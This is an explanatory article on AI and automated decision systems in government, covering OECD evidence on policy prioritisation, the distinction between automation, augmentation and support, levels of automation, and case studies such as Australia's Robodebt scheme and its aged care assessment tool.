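# AI decision support in government: setting and ordering policy priorities, and the place of human judgement

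## Policy priorities, individual cases and the kinds of AI involved

AI decision support in government is the use of computer systems to help officials decide what to fund, where to act, and how to treat individual people and firms. The systems range from fixed rules that programmers wrote decades ago to the language models behind today's chatbots. Officials use them for decisions as large as a national budget and as small as one family's benefit claim, and people often use evidence about one end of that range to argue about the other.

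*Policy prioritisation* is choosing which public problems or programmes get scarce money, staff and attention. A finance ministry, for example, might have money for only three of ten proposed programmes, which could include rural clinics, flood defences, teacher training, a land registry and a new property tax. There are 120 possible sets of three, and no minister will examine them all, so the ministry relies on cost estimates, forecasts, manifesto promises and bargaining between departments.

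If the government chooses the registry, the property tax and the clinics, it still has to decide what comes first. A property tax is hard to collect while nobody knows who owns which plot, so the registry should probably come before the tax, and the revenue may later cover the clinics' running costs. *Policy sequencing* is choosing the order in which a government carries out its policies, given that one can help or block another. Three policies can be ordered in six ways, so the 120 sets become 720 possible plans.

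### Three levels of decision

Deciding to fund clinics is a *policy choice*. Once the clinics exist, deciding which districts get the health department's few mobile testing vans this week is *operational targeting*, in which officials choose where to send limited inspectors, tests or machines within a settled programme. A clerk who rules that one patient need not pay a fee makes a *case decision*, which concerns one person, household or firm. At any of these levels, software can make the decision, recommend one or only supply facts.

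Most of the tools that work in practice operate at the lower two levels. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, collected 200 examples for its 2025 study *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Belgian authorities use a system that predicts slippery roads so they can send de-icing crews before the frost. Alberta forecasts where wildfires are likely and positions its resources in advance. Portugal's Court of Audit is introducing risk assessments to pick which public contracts to examine first. These are all examples of targeting, and none helps anyone decide whether roads, forests or audits deserve more money. For individual cases, Sweden's Public Employment Service uses a tool called BÄR, which predicts a jobseeker's chances of finding work and guides the choice of support.

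The evidence is concentrated on individual cases partly because their results are easier to check. An inspectorate makes thousands of visits a year and soon learns which of them found a fault, so a researcher can compare predictions with results. This is harder with a budget, because a government adopts only one a year and cannot compare its effects with those of the budget it rejected. Some effects also take a decade to appear.

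The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), a paper for senior budget officials, distinguishes AI that automates tasks, AI that predicts, and "prescriptive" AI that would suggest a course of action, such as an optimal budget allocation. Most finance ministries were working on automation and prediction. Academic research suggested that AI could help direct spending towards several competing aims at once, but the OECD knew of no government that used it that way.

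Korea probably comes closest to using AI to set budget priorities. Its budget system, dBrain+, draws on 63 other systems in 46 institutions, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*, and analyses the data in real time for signs of financial risk. It gives ministers warnings and numerical indicators that bear on spending choices, but it does not rank programmes. Success at lower levels of decision-making is therefore only weak evidence that AI can help a finance ministry choose between programmes. Software that finds unsafe restaurants may be no use for judging whether food hygiene should get money ahead of flood defence.

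### Four kinds of tool

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI system in its opening chapter as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". People disagree about how simple a system can be and still meet that definition. Canada's federal government avoids the dispute by using a broader term, "automated decision system", which covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", as quoted by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. The term includes both simple rules and neural networks, so how a tool works matters more than its label when weighing evidence.

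*Fixed rules* are chains of if-then statements in which people write every step. For example, if a household has two children and an income below a certain line, the system pays a certain sum. The same input always gives the same output. Tax and procurement offices have relied on such systems for years. Some experts would not call them AI, and the OECD is not quite consistent on the point. It presents Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched income data and issued wrong debt notices, as a lesson in the risks of AI, but acknowledges in a note that many would call it automated decision-making instead. A mistake in a rule affects every case that the rule covers.

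*Statistical prediction* starts from past cases whose outcome is known. Machine learning, the main modern form, adjusts a formula until it fits those cases well, a process called training, and then applies the formula to new cases. The French public finances directorate, for example, had long used an algorithm to score municipalities for financial trouble based on past tax and accounting data. Its newer model trained on four years of data to predict the fifth. In a 2022 trial on 2,500 municipalities, the new model flagged about 40% as in difficulty. The older algorithm had not flagged around 17% of those, which works out to some 170 towns. The OECD paper gives no figure for how many of the 170 really were in trouble, so it is impossible to tell whether the new model detected trouble better or raised more false alarms.

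Rule-based and predictive systems can look alike. The OECD points out in explaining its definition that a computer can learn a decision tree from data, producing a set of logical conditions that an official might have written by hand. Other learned models are so complex that nobody can follow the calculation. This is a particular problem for forecasters, because a finance ministry has to be able to explain its forecasts to parliament, and critics have called the best-performing AI forecasting models black boxes.

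*Simulation* represents how something works and calculates what would follow under given assumptions. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs has a model, PIA-V, that simulates the lifetime financial path of each beneficiary. The department uses the resulting figures for yearly spending per person and average years on benefits to cost policies and prepare budget estimates. Of the four kinds of tool, simulation suits policy choice best because it can estimate the effects of an option that nobody has tried. However, its results depend on assumptions about how people behave, and officials cannot check the results for a policy that the government rejected, as they can check a prediction against next year's outcome.

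*Language models* are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. During the debates on the 2024 budget, the French finance ministry used one to summarise 94% of 5,400 parliamentary amendments in ten minutes, with an error rate of 5 to 10%. If that rate counts summaries, about 250 to 500 of them contained an error, which is tolerable if staff check the text but dangerous otherwise. An official can also ask a language model which three programmes deserve the money, and it can answer confidently even without a sound basis.

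### Scores, thresholds and objectives

A prediction system usually produces a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely a case is to have a given feature, such as an incorrect payment or a dangerous boiler. Someone then has to set a *threshold*, the score above which officials act. A *false positive* is a case that the system flags although nothing is wrong.

Suppose an inspectorate is responsible for 10,000 buildings, 500 of which have a dangerous boiler, and a model scores each building for risk. With a high threshold, the system flags 800 buildings. Inspectors find 300 dangerous boilers, make 500 wasted visits and miss 200 dangerous boilers. With a lower threshold, the system flags 2,000 buildings. Inspectors find 420 dangerous boilers and miss only 80, but make 1,580 wasted visits. The model and its scores are the same in both cases. Which threshold is better depends on what a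 visit costs, how bad an explosion would be and how many inspectors there are. A false positive here wastes an hour, but the same 500 errors would be much more serious if each flag stopped a family's income.

The example also shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. Under the high threshold, the system wrongly flags only about 5% of safe buildings (500 of 9,500), but more than 60% of the buildings it flags are safe. This is because safe buildings outnumber dangerous ones by nineteen to one, and the same happens wherever a system searches for something rare.

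The score is based on an *objective*, the stated quantity or weighted set of goals that people set a model to improve. The OECD notes that an objective may be explicit, where a developer programs it directly, or implicit in a set of rules or in what a system learns. Implicit objectives are easy to overlook. A model trained on old inspection records learns where inspectors found faults, which differs somewhat from where the faults were, because the records omit faults in buildings that inspectors didn't visit.

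Small changes in an objective can redirect a great deal of effort. If the inspectorate wants to find as many dangerous boilers as possible, its staff will go wherever the scores are highest. If it wants to protect as many people as possible, they will spend more time in tower blocks. The finance ministry's choice is harder. Aiming to save lives might favour clinics and flood defences, while aiming for economic growth might put the land registry first. If the ministry combines the two aims, the ranking depends on the weight given to each. A model can work out the consequences of each set of weights, and past budgets may even show roughly which weights earlier governments applied, but neither settles which weights the next government ought to use.

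### How far governments use AI, and for which purposes

The best available counts come from the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). Thirty-six of the OECD's 38 member countries took part, all except Germany and the United States. Of these, 35 reported using AI in at least one of four areas of government.

| Area of government | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 countries (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
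| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | no data | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Governments' use of AI has grown quickly in administration but hardly at all in policymaking. Among the 33 countries that answered both times, the number reporting AI in policymaking rose from 11 to 12. Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye changed their answers from yes to no, while others changed from no to yes. The three governments may have stopped using a tool, or different officials may have interpreted the question differently.

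The OECD explains the gap partly by the nature of the work. Sorting documents is a structured task with plenty of data, whereas policymaking carries higher stakes and involves contested judgements. This explanation is plausible, but the survey does not test it.

A yes in this table can reflect very little use of AI. A country that tried one tool in one office counts the same as a country that uses AI in every ministry, and the survey leaves out regional and local government. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that in many countries the use cases are still largely pilots and proofs of concept. Despite the 2025 label, the answers cover January 2023 to December 2024, so they are old, especially for language models.

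"Policymaking" is also a loosely defined category. The OECD's example is Parlex, a British research assistant that searches what members of parliament have said on a subject. It may well help an official prepare a minister, but it does not compare one programme with another. In the same survey, 15 countries reported using generative AI, which includes language models, to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. Since only 13 reported any AI in policymaking, at least two governments must not count such summaries as policymaking. The survey does not show how many countries use AI to choose between programmes, and the number could be far below 13.

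Errors in the other direction are also likely. Officials told the OECD that older and narrower systems have become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them as AI. That would mostly lower the counts for routine administration, such as in tax offices. The unit of counting also affects the results. Of the 36 countries, 64% reported some use of generative AI, but it accounted for only 61 of the 1,343 systems in a European Commission database. A country needs only one chatbot to be included in the first figure. The survey does support the modest conclusion that central governments use AI much more widely to run programmes than to choose them.

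There is even less evidence on whether any of this works. Only 10 of the 36 countries reported studies measuring the impact of AI use cases, financial or otherwise, and the OECD counted studies made in advance as well as those made afterwards. The underlying country table lists nine governments with a study of a specific use case, but 20 of the 36 reported at least one kind of measurement when effects across a sector, across government or on society are included. Half of the 36 said that they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings, but the OECD itself asks what that evidence consists of.

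The OECD found in 2025 that many finance ministries expected large productivity gains from AI, but that public studies of cost were rare and impact assessments were "often anecdotal". The better studies elsewhere deal mainly with office work. Australia and the United Kingdom, for example, evaluated how government-wide trials of Microsoft Copilot, a commercial writing and search assistant, affected productivity and staff experience. A ministry deciding between clinics and flood defences would instead need evidence on whether the tool led to better choices.

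## Automation, augmentation and support: who makes the decision

Whether a tool leads to better choices depends partly on who makes them. If software sets a family's benefit and nobody looks at the claim, the decision is only as good as the software. If an official decides with the software's help, the outcome also depends on what she sees, how much time she has and whether she may disagree. Three terms describe the possible roles:

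- *Decision automation*: the system makes the decision, and it takes effect without a person deciding the case.
- *Decision augmentation*: the system recommends one or more decisions, and a person chooses.
- *Decision support*: the system supplies facts, diagnoses or forecasts, and a person forms and makes the decision.

Support becomes augmentation when the system proposes a decision. "This household's income rose by 40% last month" is support, while "reduce the payment to 240 euros" is augmentation. Augmentation becomes automation when nobody decides the case before the result takes effect. The decision is still automated if programmers wrote the rules and a judge hears an appeal a year later, because neither decides the case at the time.

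### A scheme from business

The definitions closely follow those in Starita's *Would You Let Artificial Intelligence Make Your Pay Decisions?* (2021), written for Gartner, a technology research and advisory company. She separates the roles by who makes the final decision and by the kind of analysis involved. All three roles include predictive analysis, so a tool that makes forecasts could have any of them.

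Starita's rule for choosing a role has two variables, time and complexity. Time is the span between noticing a threat or opportunity and acting on it, which may be microseconds in share trading and years for a merger. Complexity has four levels: simple situations with stable causes and effects, such as payroll; complicated ones that need expertise, such as insurance fraud; complex ones with many interdependent parts; and chaotic ones, such as natural disasters. Simple decisions due within about 15 minutes suit automation. Complicated decisions, or those due within minutes or hours, suit augmentation. Complex or chaotic decisions, and any that are not urgent, suit support.

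This is a reasonable first sorting, but the two variables can conflict. A flood is chaotic, which is a reason for support, but a rescue service may have only minutes, which is a reason for augmentation. A housing claim often rests on a simple formula, but the office has weeks to decide it.

More seriously, Starita wrote the article for businesses and does not mention rights or legitimacy. An employee who dislikes a pay decision can bargain or leave, but a claimant cannot take her claim to a competing housing office. Roehl and Crompvoets point out in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* that automated administrative decisions directly exercise public authority over citizens and firms. A government therefore has to ask whether the law lets it delegate the decision, whether it can give reasons and whether the person can appeal. The speed and simplicity of a decision do not answer these questions,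 since a decision to end a family's rent support may be both simple and quick.

*Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023), the Institute on Governance's Canadian study of controversial public systems, is one attempt to bring such concerns into the choice. It proposes adding the risks from a system's "boundability", reversibility and explainability, then multiplying the sum by the risk from its visibility. The formula is only conceptual, but any public version of Starita's rule should include at least reversibility, because an eviction is harder to undo than an underpayment, which an office can correct the next month.

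Gartner's later advice to governments does cover rights, recommending that people keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases (Gartner, 2026). It predicts that by 2028 at least 80% of governments will use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to automate routine decisions. It also predicts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI and a "human in the loop" for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Both forecasts come from a company that sells advice on the subject. Gartner also uses "automated" loosely in the second forecast, because if a person has to approve each case, the system's role is augmentation.

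Other sources also define these labels differently. Gartner slides from 2021 put "supporting facts or recommendations" under decision support, whereas Starita, in the same year, reserved recommendations for augmentation. Like Gartner, the Institute on Governance counts systems that make recommendations as "automated decision-support". A supplier that sells "decision support" may therefore be offering software that recommends what officials should do. The institute also has a category for detection, alerts and notifications, which could cover any of the three roles, and it acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories can be fuzzy.

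### Levels of automation

Engineers had been working on the same problem for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could cope alone with jobs that differed each time, so designers had to decide how much of a job to give the computer. The report described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At slightly higher levels, the computer lists options or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at level 7, it acts and then reports. At level 10, it decides alone what to do and whether to tell anyone.

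Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, applies Simmler and Frischknecht's shorter 2021 scale to government. The right-hand column below translates the scale into the three roles and is not part of the original.

| Level | What happens | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system offers options and a person chooses | Augmentation |
| 2 | The system acts after a person approves | Augmentation |
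| 3 | The system acts unless a person vetoes | Augmentation if someone examines the case in time, otherwise automation |
| 4 | The system acts, then informs a person | Automation |
| 5 | The system acts without informing anyone | Automation |

None of the levels is decision support in the strict sense, because the system offers decisions even at level 1. Van Rooy still calls level 1 "decision support", which is another reason to judge a system by what it does rather than what it is called.

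The step from level 2 to level 3 matters a great deal in a busy office. If the system proposes to stop a family's payment and the official has no time to look, the family keeps its money at level 2 but loses it at level 3. Van Rooy lists among common human biases a preference for doing nothing, because harm seems worse when action causes it. An official with that bias might leave doubtful cases alone at either level, with opposite results for the family.

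Designers still use levels of this kind. *Designing by Degree* (2026), by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, treats them as part of a shared language for designing teams of people and machines. Sheridan himself was more cautious, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

A single scale of automation gives a whole job one number, even though a system may do some parts and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

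Suppose officials in two housing offices decide every claim themselves, so both offices have decision support. In one, the official collects the payslips and does most of the sums herself, using only a database. In the other, software fetches the tax records, works out average income and writes a summary. The official then chooses the award and the software pays it. The first office automates little of any of the four functions, while the second automates much of the gathering, analysis and action but none of the choosing. The three labels don't capture this difference. If the tax records omit cash wages, or the average hides three months without work, the official in the second office may never find out, and so may base her choice on a mistaken picture.

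Grading the functions separately also shows the opposite arrangement, in which software makes the decision and a person carries it out. For example, an official may print and post the letters without having any part in the decision.

Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them, so its effects are hard to predict. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested different levels of automation in a control task where the situation kept changing. Performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. When the system chose among the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. The worse performance when generating options together counts against Starita's expectation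 that augmentation will combine human knowledge with computing power effectively.

However, it is weak evidence about a benefits office, where an official works from a file and nothing changes from second to second. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that the existing models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems of real workplaces instead of constrained, artificial situations. Until more researchers do, the levels are useful for describing a system but a poor basis for predicting whether its users will decide well.

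### One housing claim in three roles

Suppose a housing office pays the gap between a tenant's rent and 30% of her normal monthly income, up to 400 euros. A mother of two pays 900 euros in rent and normally earns 1,600. Thirty per cent of her income is 480 euros, so the gap is 420 and she should get the maximum. But last month her employer added 600 euros of holiday pay, so the latest payroll record shows 2,200 euros, which would reduce the gap to 240.

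The inputs are the same under all three roles: her claim form, her tenancy contract and a year of payroll records. The formula in the software uses the latest month of payroll.

| | Automation | Augmentation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system produces | An award of 240 euros | A recommendation to pay 240 euros | A summary of rent, income and household, with no amount |
| What the official sees | Nothing, unless the mother complains | The recommendation, with a link to the payroll records | Twelve months of pay, and a note that the latest month is unusual |
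| Who signs | Nobody signs this case; the letter carries the office's name | The official | The official |
| What the mother can contest | The income figure, the sums and the use of a single month | The same, and the official's reasons for agreeing | The official's finding on normal income, and anything missing from the summary |

Under automation, somebody had to define "normal income" as something a program could calculate, and chose last month's pay. This choice makes the software simpler, but it also changes how much each person receives. The Institute on Governance found that public bodies sometimes changed eligibility criteria to suit labour-saving automation, which in some cases harmed the people affected. Here, nobody looks at the mother's claim until she complains. She loses 160 euros a month until she notices the mistake, and she can notice it only if the letter states the income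 figure.

Under augmentation the official can catch the error before any money is lost, but only if she opens the payroll records. A screen that shows only "recommended award: 240 euros" gives her no reason to. The signed letter that the mother receives need not mention that there was a recommendation, so she may argue in her appeal against reasoning that the official never followed.

Under support, the official has to work out what normal income means before she can name an amount, so she is more likely to consider the holiday pay. This takes longer, and another official might decide that holiday pay does count, so two identical families could receive different awards. The automated version would give both families the same award, but it would be too low.

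### Cases that do not fit the labels

Suppose the office uses the augmentation version, and in one month the system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which officials change 50. Officials who accept 99.5% of the recommendations may still be reviewing them carefully, since nearly all may be right. But if an audit finds that 600 were wrong and that the officials corrected only 30 of those, or 5%, the process is close to automation, even though officials sign the decisions. Workload may be the reason, since five officials working seven hours a day for 20 days have about four minutes for each claim.

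This pattern is much older than modern AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, whom designers traditionally left responsible for abnormal conditions. An official who approves routine claims all day and must spot the rare bad one is in a similar position. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, would make the task harder. Even when a person signs the final decision, the system's output may legally count as an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case, the European Union's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender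 draws strongly on it.

Other tools give staff no choice about the result. For example, an assessor visits an elderly tenant, asks questions and enters the answers, and the software assigns one of five levels of help, which she is not allowed to change. Australia's aged care assessment tool worked in a similar way when it was introduced. This is decision automation, even though a trained person carries out the assessment and may sign the form. Her judgement affects only the inputs, such as whether a man who climbs the stairs once a day in pain "can manage stairs". If she thinks the result is wrong, she can change it only by entering different answers, which makes the record of his condition inaccurate.

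A ranking can determine the outcome of cases that no official has decided. Suppose 6,000 households ask for emergency housing, a model ranks them by predicted urgency, and staff have time to interview 2,000. For the households at the top, the ranking is decision support, because an official still meets them and decides. For the other 4,000, it comes close to an automated refusal. They get no interview, no official opens their case and so none can override the result, and without a refusal letter they have nothing to appeal against.

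If software ranks 300 spending proposals and the minister reads only the top 20, the minister chooses freely among those 20, but the ranking has already eliminated the other 280. Reading a random sample of the rest would help show whether the software had ranked any good proposals too low.

A forecast that a river has a 70% chance of flooding is decision support. But if the housing office has a rule to open emergency shelters and pay every household in the district 300 euros whenever the forecast passes 60%, this is automation, however simple the model, because nobody decides anything on the day. People chose the threshold and the payment months earlier, and a quiet month may be a better time to think about them than the night of a storm. But they could not foresee a broken river gauge, so someone needs the power to stop the payments, or to start them when the forecast fails.

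Gartner (2026), writing about business software, now distinguishes AI systems by whether they have delegated authority to trigger action. That test classifies the flood rule correctly and explains why a crude model connected to the payment system may need closer control than an advanced chatbot that can only give advice.

### Questions that reveal a system's real role

Whether a person or a system makes the decision can have legal consequences. Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, compares the law in eleven EU countries on fully automated decisions and on partly automated proceedings. An office that puts its system in the wrong group may apply the wrong safeguards. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, noted that governments were making more use of both fully and partly automated decision-making, but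 few studies had explicitly analysed how they relate to good administration.

It helps to ask about each decision separately rather than about the product as a whole. The same software might check a tenant's identity automatically, recommend an award and summarise a dispute over who lives in the flat. Gartner similarly advises governments to govern decisions, not just isolated pieces of AI.

An identifiable person should be able to override the system by changing the result, not only the inputs, before it takes effect. That official has less power than the written procedures suggest if accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification and a manager's approval.

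If officials almost never override the system's recommendations, that is a reason to investigate. The office could choose 200 claims at random and have officials decide them without seeing the recommendation. If their decisions differ from the hidden recommendation on 30 of the 200 claims, but they normally change only one recommendation in 200, seeing the recommendation strongly affects what they decide. To find out whether it also improves their decisions, someone who knows neither the recommendation nor the official's decision would need to review those 30 files carefully.

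An official who receives only an amount or a score can check very little. She also needs the main facts behind it, the sources of those facts and a way to find out what the system left out. When the system ranks cases, someone also has to see some of those below the cut-off.

The simplest way to find out what happens by default is to ask what would happen if every official were away for a week. If awards and refusals would still take effect, the system is making decisions and the officials have at most a veto. If everything would stop, the office depends on their approval, but stopping also has consequences. A family waiting for its first payment would go on waiting, even if a family already receiving support might keep it.

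The default also matters for national budgets. Suppose a model proposes how to divide spending among ministries and the cabinet cannot agree by the deadline. The law might keep last year's budget in place, or it might put the model's figures into effect. In the second case, the model would set the budget whenever ministers failed to agree in time, even if the government officially called it decision support.

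## Benefits: when a system sets what people receive

Benefits agencies have calculated payments by computer for decades, mostly with fixed rules. Someone first turns the law into code. The system then fetches data about each person, calculates their entitlement and sends them a notice. A mistake in the code affects every similar case, sometimes for years before anyone finds it.

### From the law to a payment

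Suppose a law grants 100 euros a month for each child under 18 who lives with a parent in the country. A programmer can write most of this rule in a few lines of code. But some children spend alternate weeks with separated parents, and some parents work abroad from March to October. A clerk can settle such cases as they come up, but the programmer has to settle them in advance for everybody, and so makes a small piece of policy that parliament never discussed.

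The law may also change after the code is written. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework checks whether jobseekers attend appointments and look for work, and can stop their payments automatically. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examines why the employment department developed a change in the law but did not carry it into its own policies and processes. The Ombudsman counted 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Even a one-word amendment, such as replacing "must cancel" with "may cancel", can cause this kind of problem, because an official then has to consider whether cancelling is right, and the old code cancels without that step.

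Accurate data can still be unsuitable for calculating a benefit. A tax office usually has a record of what someone earned in a year, but a benefit may depend on what they earned in a particular fortnight. Computers are best at the arithmetic, but a system that uses the wrong income will still calculate the wrong payment.

The notice is the recipient's main chance to spot the mistake, if she can understand it. Centrelink, Australia's social security agency, calculated debts with systems called ADEX and MultiCal, whose print-outs were full of acronyms. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, explain that the designers had built the systems for the convenience of data-entry staff. Officials who reviewed disputed debts had little time and often concentrated on basic points, such as whether the person had a partner, so they could also miss less obvious typing errors.

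### Age, residence and need

Checks of age, residence and registered income suit automation because two officials with the same records would nearly always reach the same answer. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, considers simple rule-based algorithms well suited to many kinds of eligibility screening. Machine learning is better at finding patterns in data, which is of little use for checking whether someone has reached a qualifying age, such as 67.

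Automation seems to work well in Estonia's benefits administration. Huynh (2025) interviewed public servants in Estonia and Denmark for the master's thesis *Front-Line Public Servants’ Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*. Staff who handled benefits worked with clear criteria and standardised data from linked state databases, and automated systems already did part of their eligibility checks. They reported faster processing, better compliance with the rules and fewer human errors, and they were open to more automation as long as people still oversaw it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it consists of staff impressions, without measured error rates or recipients' accounts. Similarly, Bednarz and Zalnieriute credit early digitisation at Australia's Centrelink with considerable efficiency gains, and with protecting the quality of decisions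 while the agency was losing experienced staff.

Social workers in Huynh's study were much more sceptical. Their clients' situations varied, and they learned much of what they needed to know through conversation. For example, how much help a woman with early dementia needs to stay in her own home depends on whether she leaves the stove on, whether she gets visits from her daughter and whether she admits to either. Two good assessors might disagree, and the form may have no place to record the most important fact.

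To automate a decision like this, an agency has to replace the question with one that a computer can answer. Australia's disability pension shows how much changing the question can matter, even though people still did the assessments. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute, a claimant originally had to show an actual 85% incapacity for work. In the 1990s the government changed the test to whether people with that class of impairment could in theory do any job anywhere in the country, and required minimum scores from a set of tables. These and related changes considerably reduced the number of people who qualified. Scores are easier to apply consistently, but a score for a damaged hip doesn't show whether a 58-year-old roofer can find work.

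New Zealand has tried to set limits in law on which welfare decisions can be automated. In May 2026 its parliament passed a bill that allows wider use of automated decisions where, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), they "are straightforward and do not require discretion". The government also noted that automated decision-making is not generative AI. The principle is sound, but much will depend on who classifies a decision as straightforward. Deciding whether someone lives with a partner, for example, can be difficult when a couple has separated but still shares a flat because they can't afford two.

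### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security, and ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and treated the average as their earnings in each one. The calculation followed a fixed rule of division and subtraction, without machine learning. More advanced AI would not have fixed the scheme, because an annual total does not show what a person earned in each fortnight.

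Suppose, with simplified numbers, that a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 150. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She reports this truthfully and receives the full 600 dollars each time, a total of 7,800. She then leaves the benefit for a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight, and by the end of the year she has earned 26,000 dollars and owes none of the benefit back.

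| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | 0 | 425 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 175 |
| Benefit paid | 600 | 600 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 425 |

Averaging spreads the 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned 1,000 a fortnight while she was out of work. Thirteen apparent overpayments of 425 dollars add up to a debt of 5,525. The same average would also entitle her to 175 dollars in each fortnight that she worked, but she had stopped claiming by then, so nothing offsets the debt. The method is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or changed.

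The scheme also meant that the agency no longer had to find out what the woman had earned each fortnight. Instead, she had to disprove its estimate, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had since closed. Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast this with a Swedish student welfare programme, where case officers explained how they had treated yearly income and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information.

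Australia issued 470,000 unlawful debt notices, according to research that Huynh cites, and Bednarz and Zalnieriute put the size of the failure at 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The notices were unlawful because entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average does not prove. Justice Murphy, who approved a class action settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and held that its faults should have been obvious to the senior officials in charge and to the responsible minister. In July 2023 the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found the scheme neither fair nor legal and made 57 recommendations.

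People could appeal throughout, but the tribunals that review individual decisions corrected only about 0.05% of Robodebt errors. Bednarz and Zalnieriute blame this partly on the government, which they say "gamed" the review system. An agency can accept a loss in one case and keep using the same calculation in others. Court proceedings and the class action eventually ended the scheme. Every debt calculated by averaging had the same legal flaw, so a lawyer could have found it by examining a single case before the first notice was sent.

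### The aged care tool that assessors cannot override

Australia now has a similar argument about a system that makes a much harder decision. Its Support at Home programme pays for care that helps older people stay out of nursing homes. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based.

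The eight funding levels range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. A result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The article says the levels came from experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers implied. Ideally, researchers would have assessed many people, recorded the services they received and checked whether those services led to good outcomes, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The tool also combines 11 separate tests, and the errors in each can add up.

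A Senate hearing learned that, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government had decided to remove assessors' power to override the result, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The government made the tool compulsory in November 2025. Assessors still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), but only within the algorithm's limits.

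The health department argues that standardised decisions share out limited funding consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because without them a persuasive family or a generous assessor could get one person more help than an equally frail neighbour. But consistent awards can still be wrong, as in the housing example, and a ban on overrides removes the most direct way to find these errors, because assessors who disagree leave no record of what they would have decided.

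By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported. In many cases, the tool had assigned people a lower level of support after they asked for a new assessment because their health had deteriorated. The number of requests is small compared with the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because applicants often don't know the reasoning behind their score and many are too ill to pursue a complaint.

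On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman published the results of a six-month investigation, which found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department had not followed two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on Robodebt. The Commission had recommended that people receive plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and that agencies publish the rules and algorithms they used. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated systems. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

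The Ombudsman's findings are strong evidence of poor administration, but they do not show whether the algorithm or experienced assessors would make better awards, because he did not test how often the tool's clinical results were wrong. He also considered the law defective and recommended changing it to let assessors substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate.

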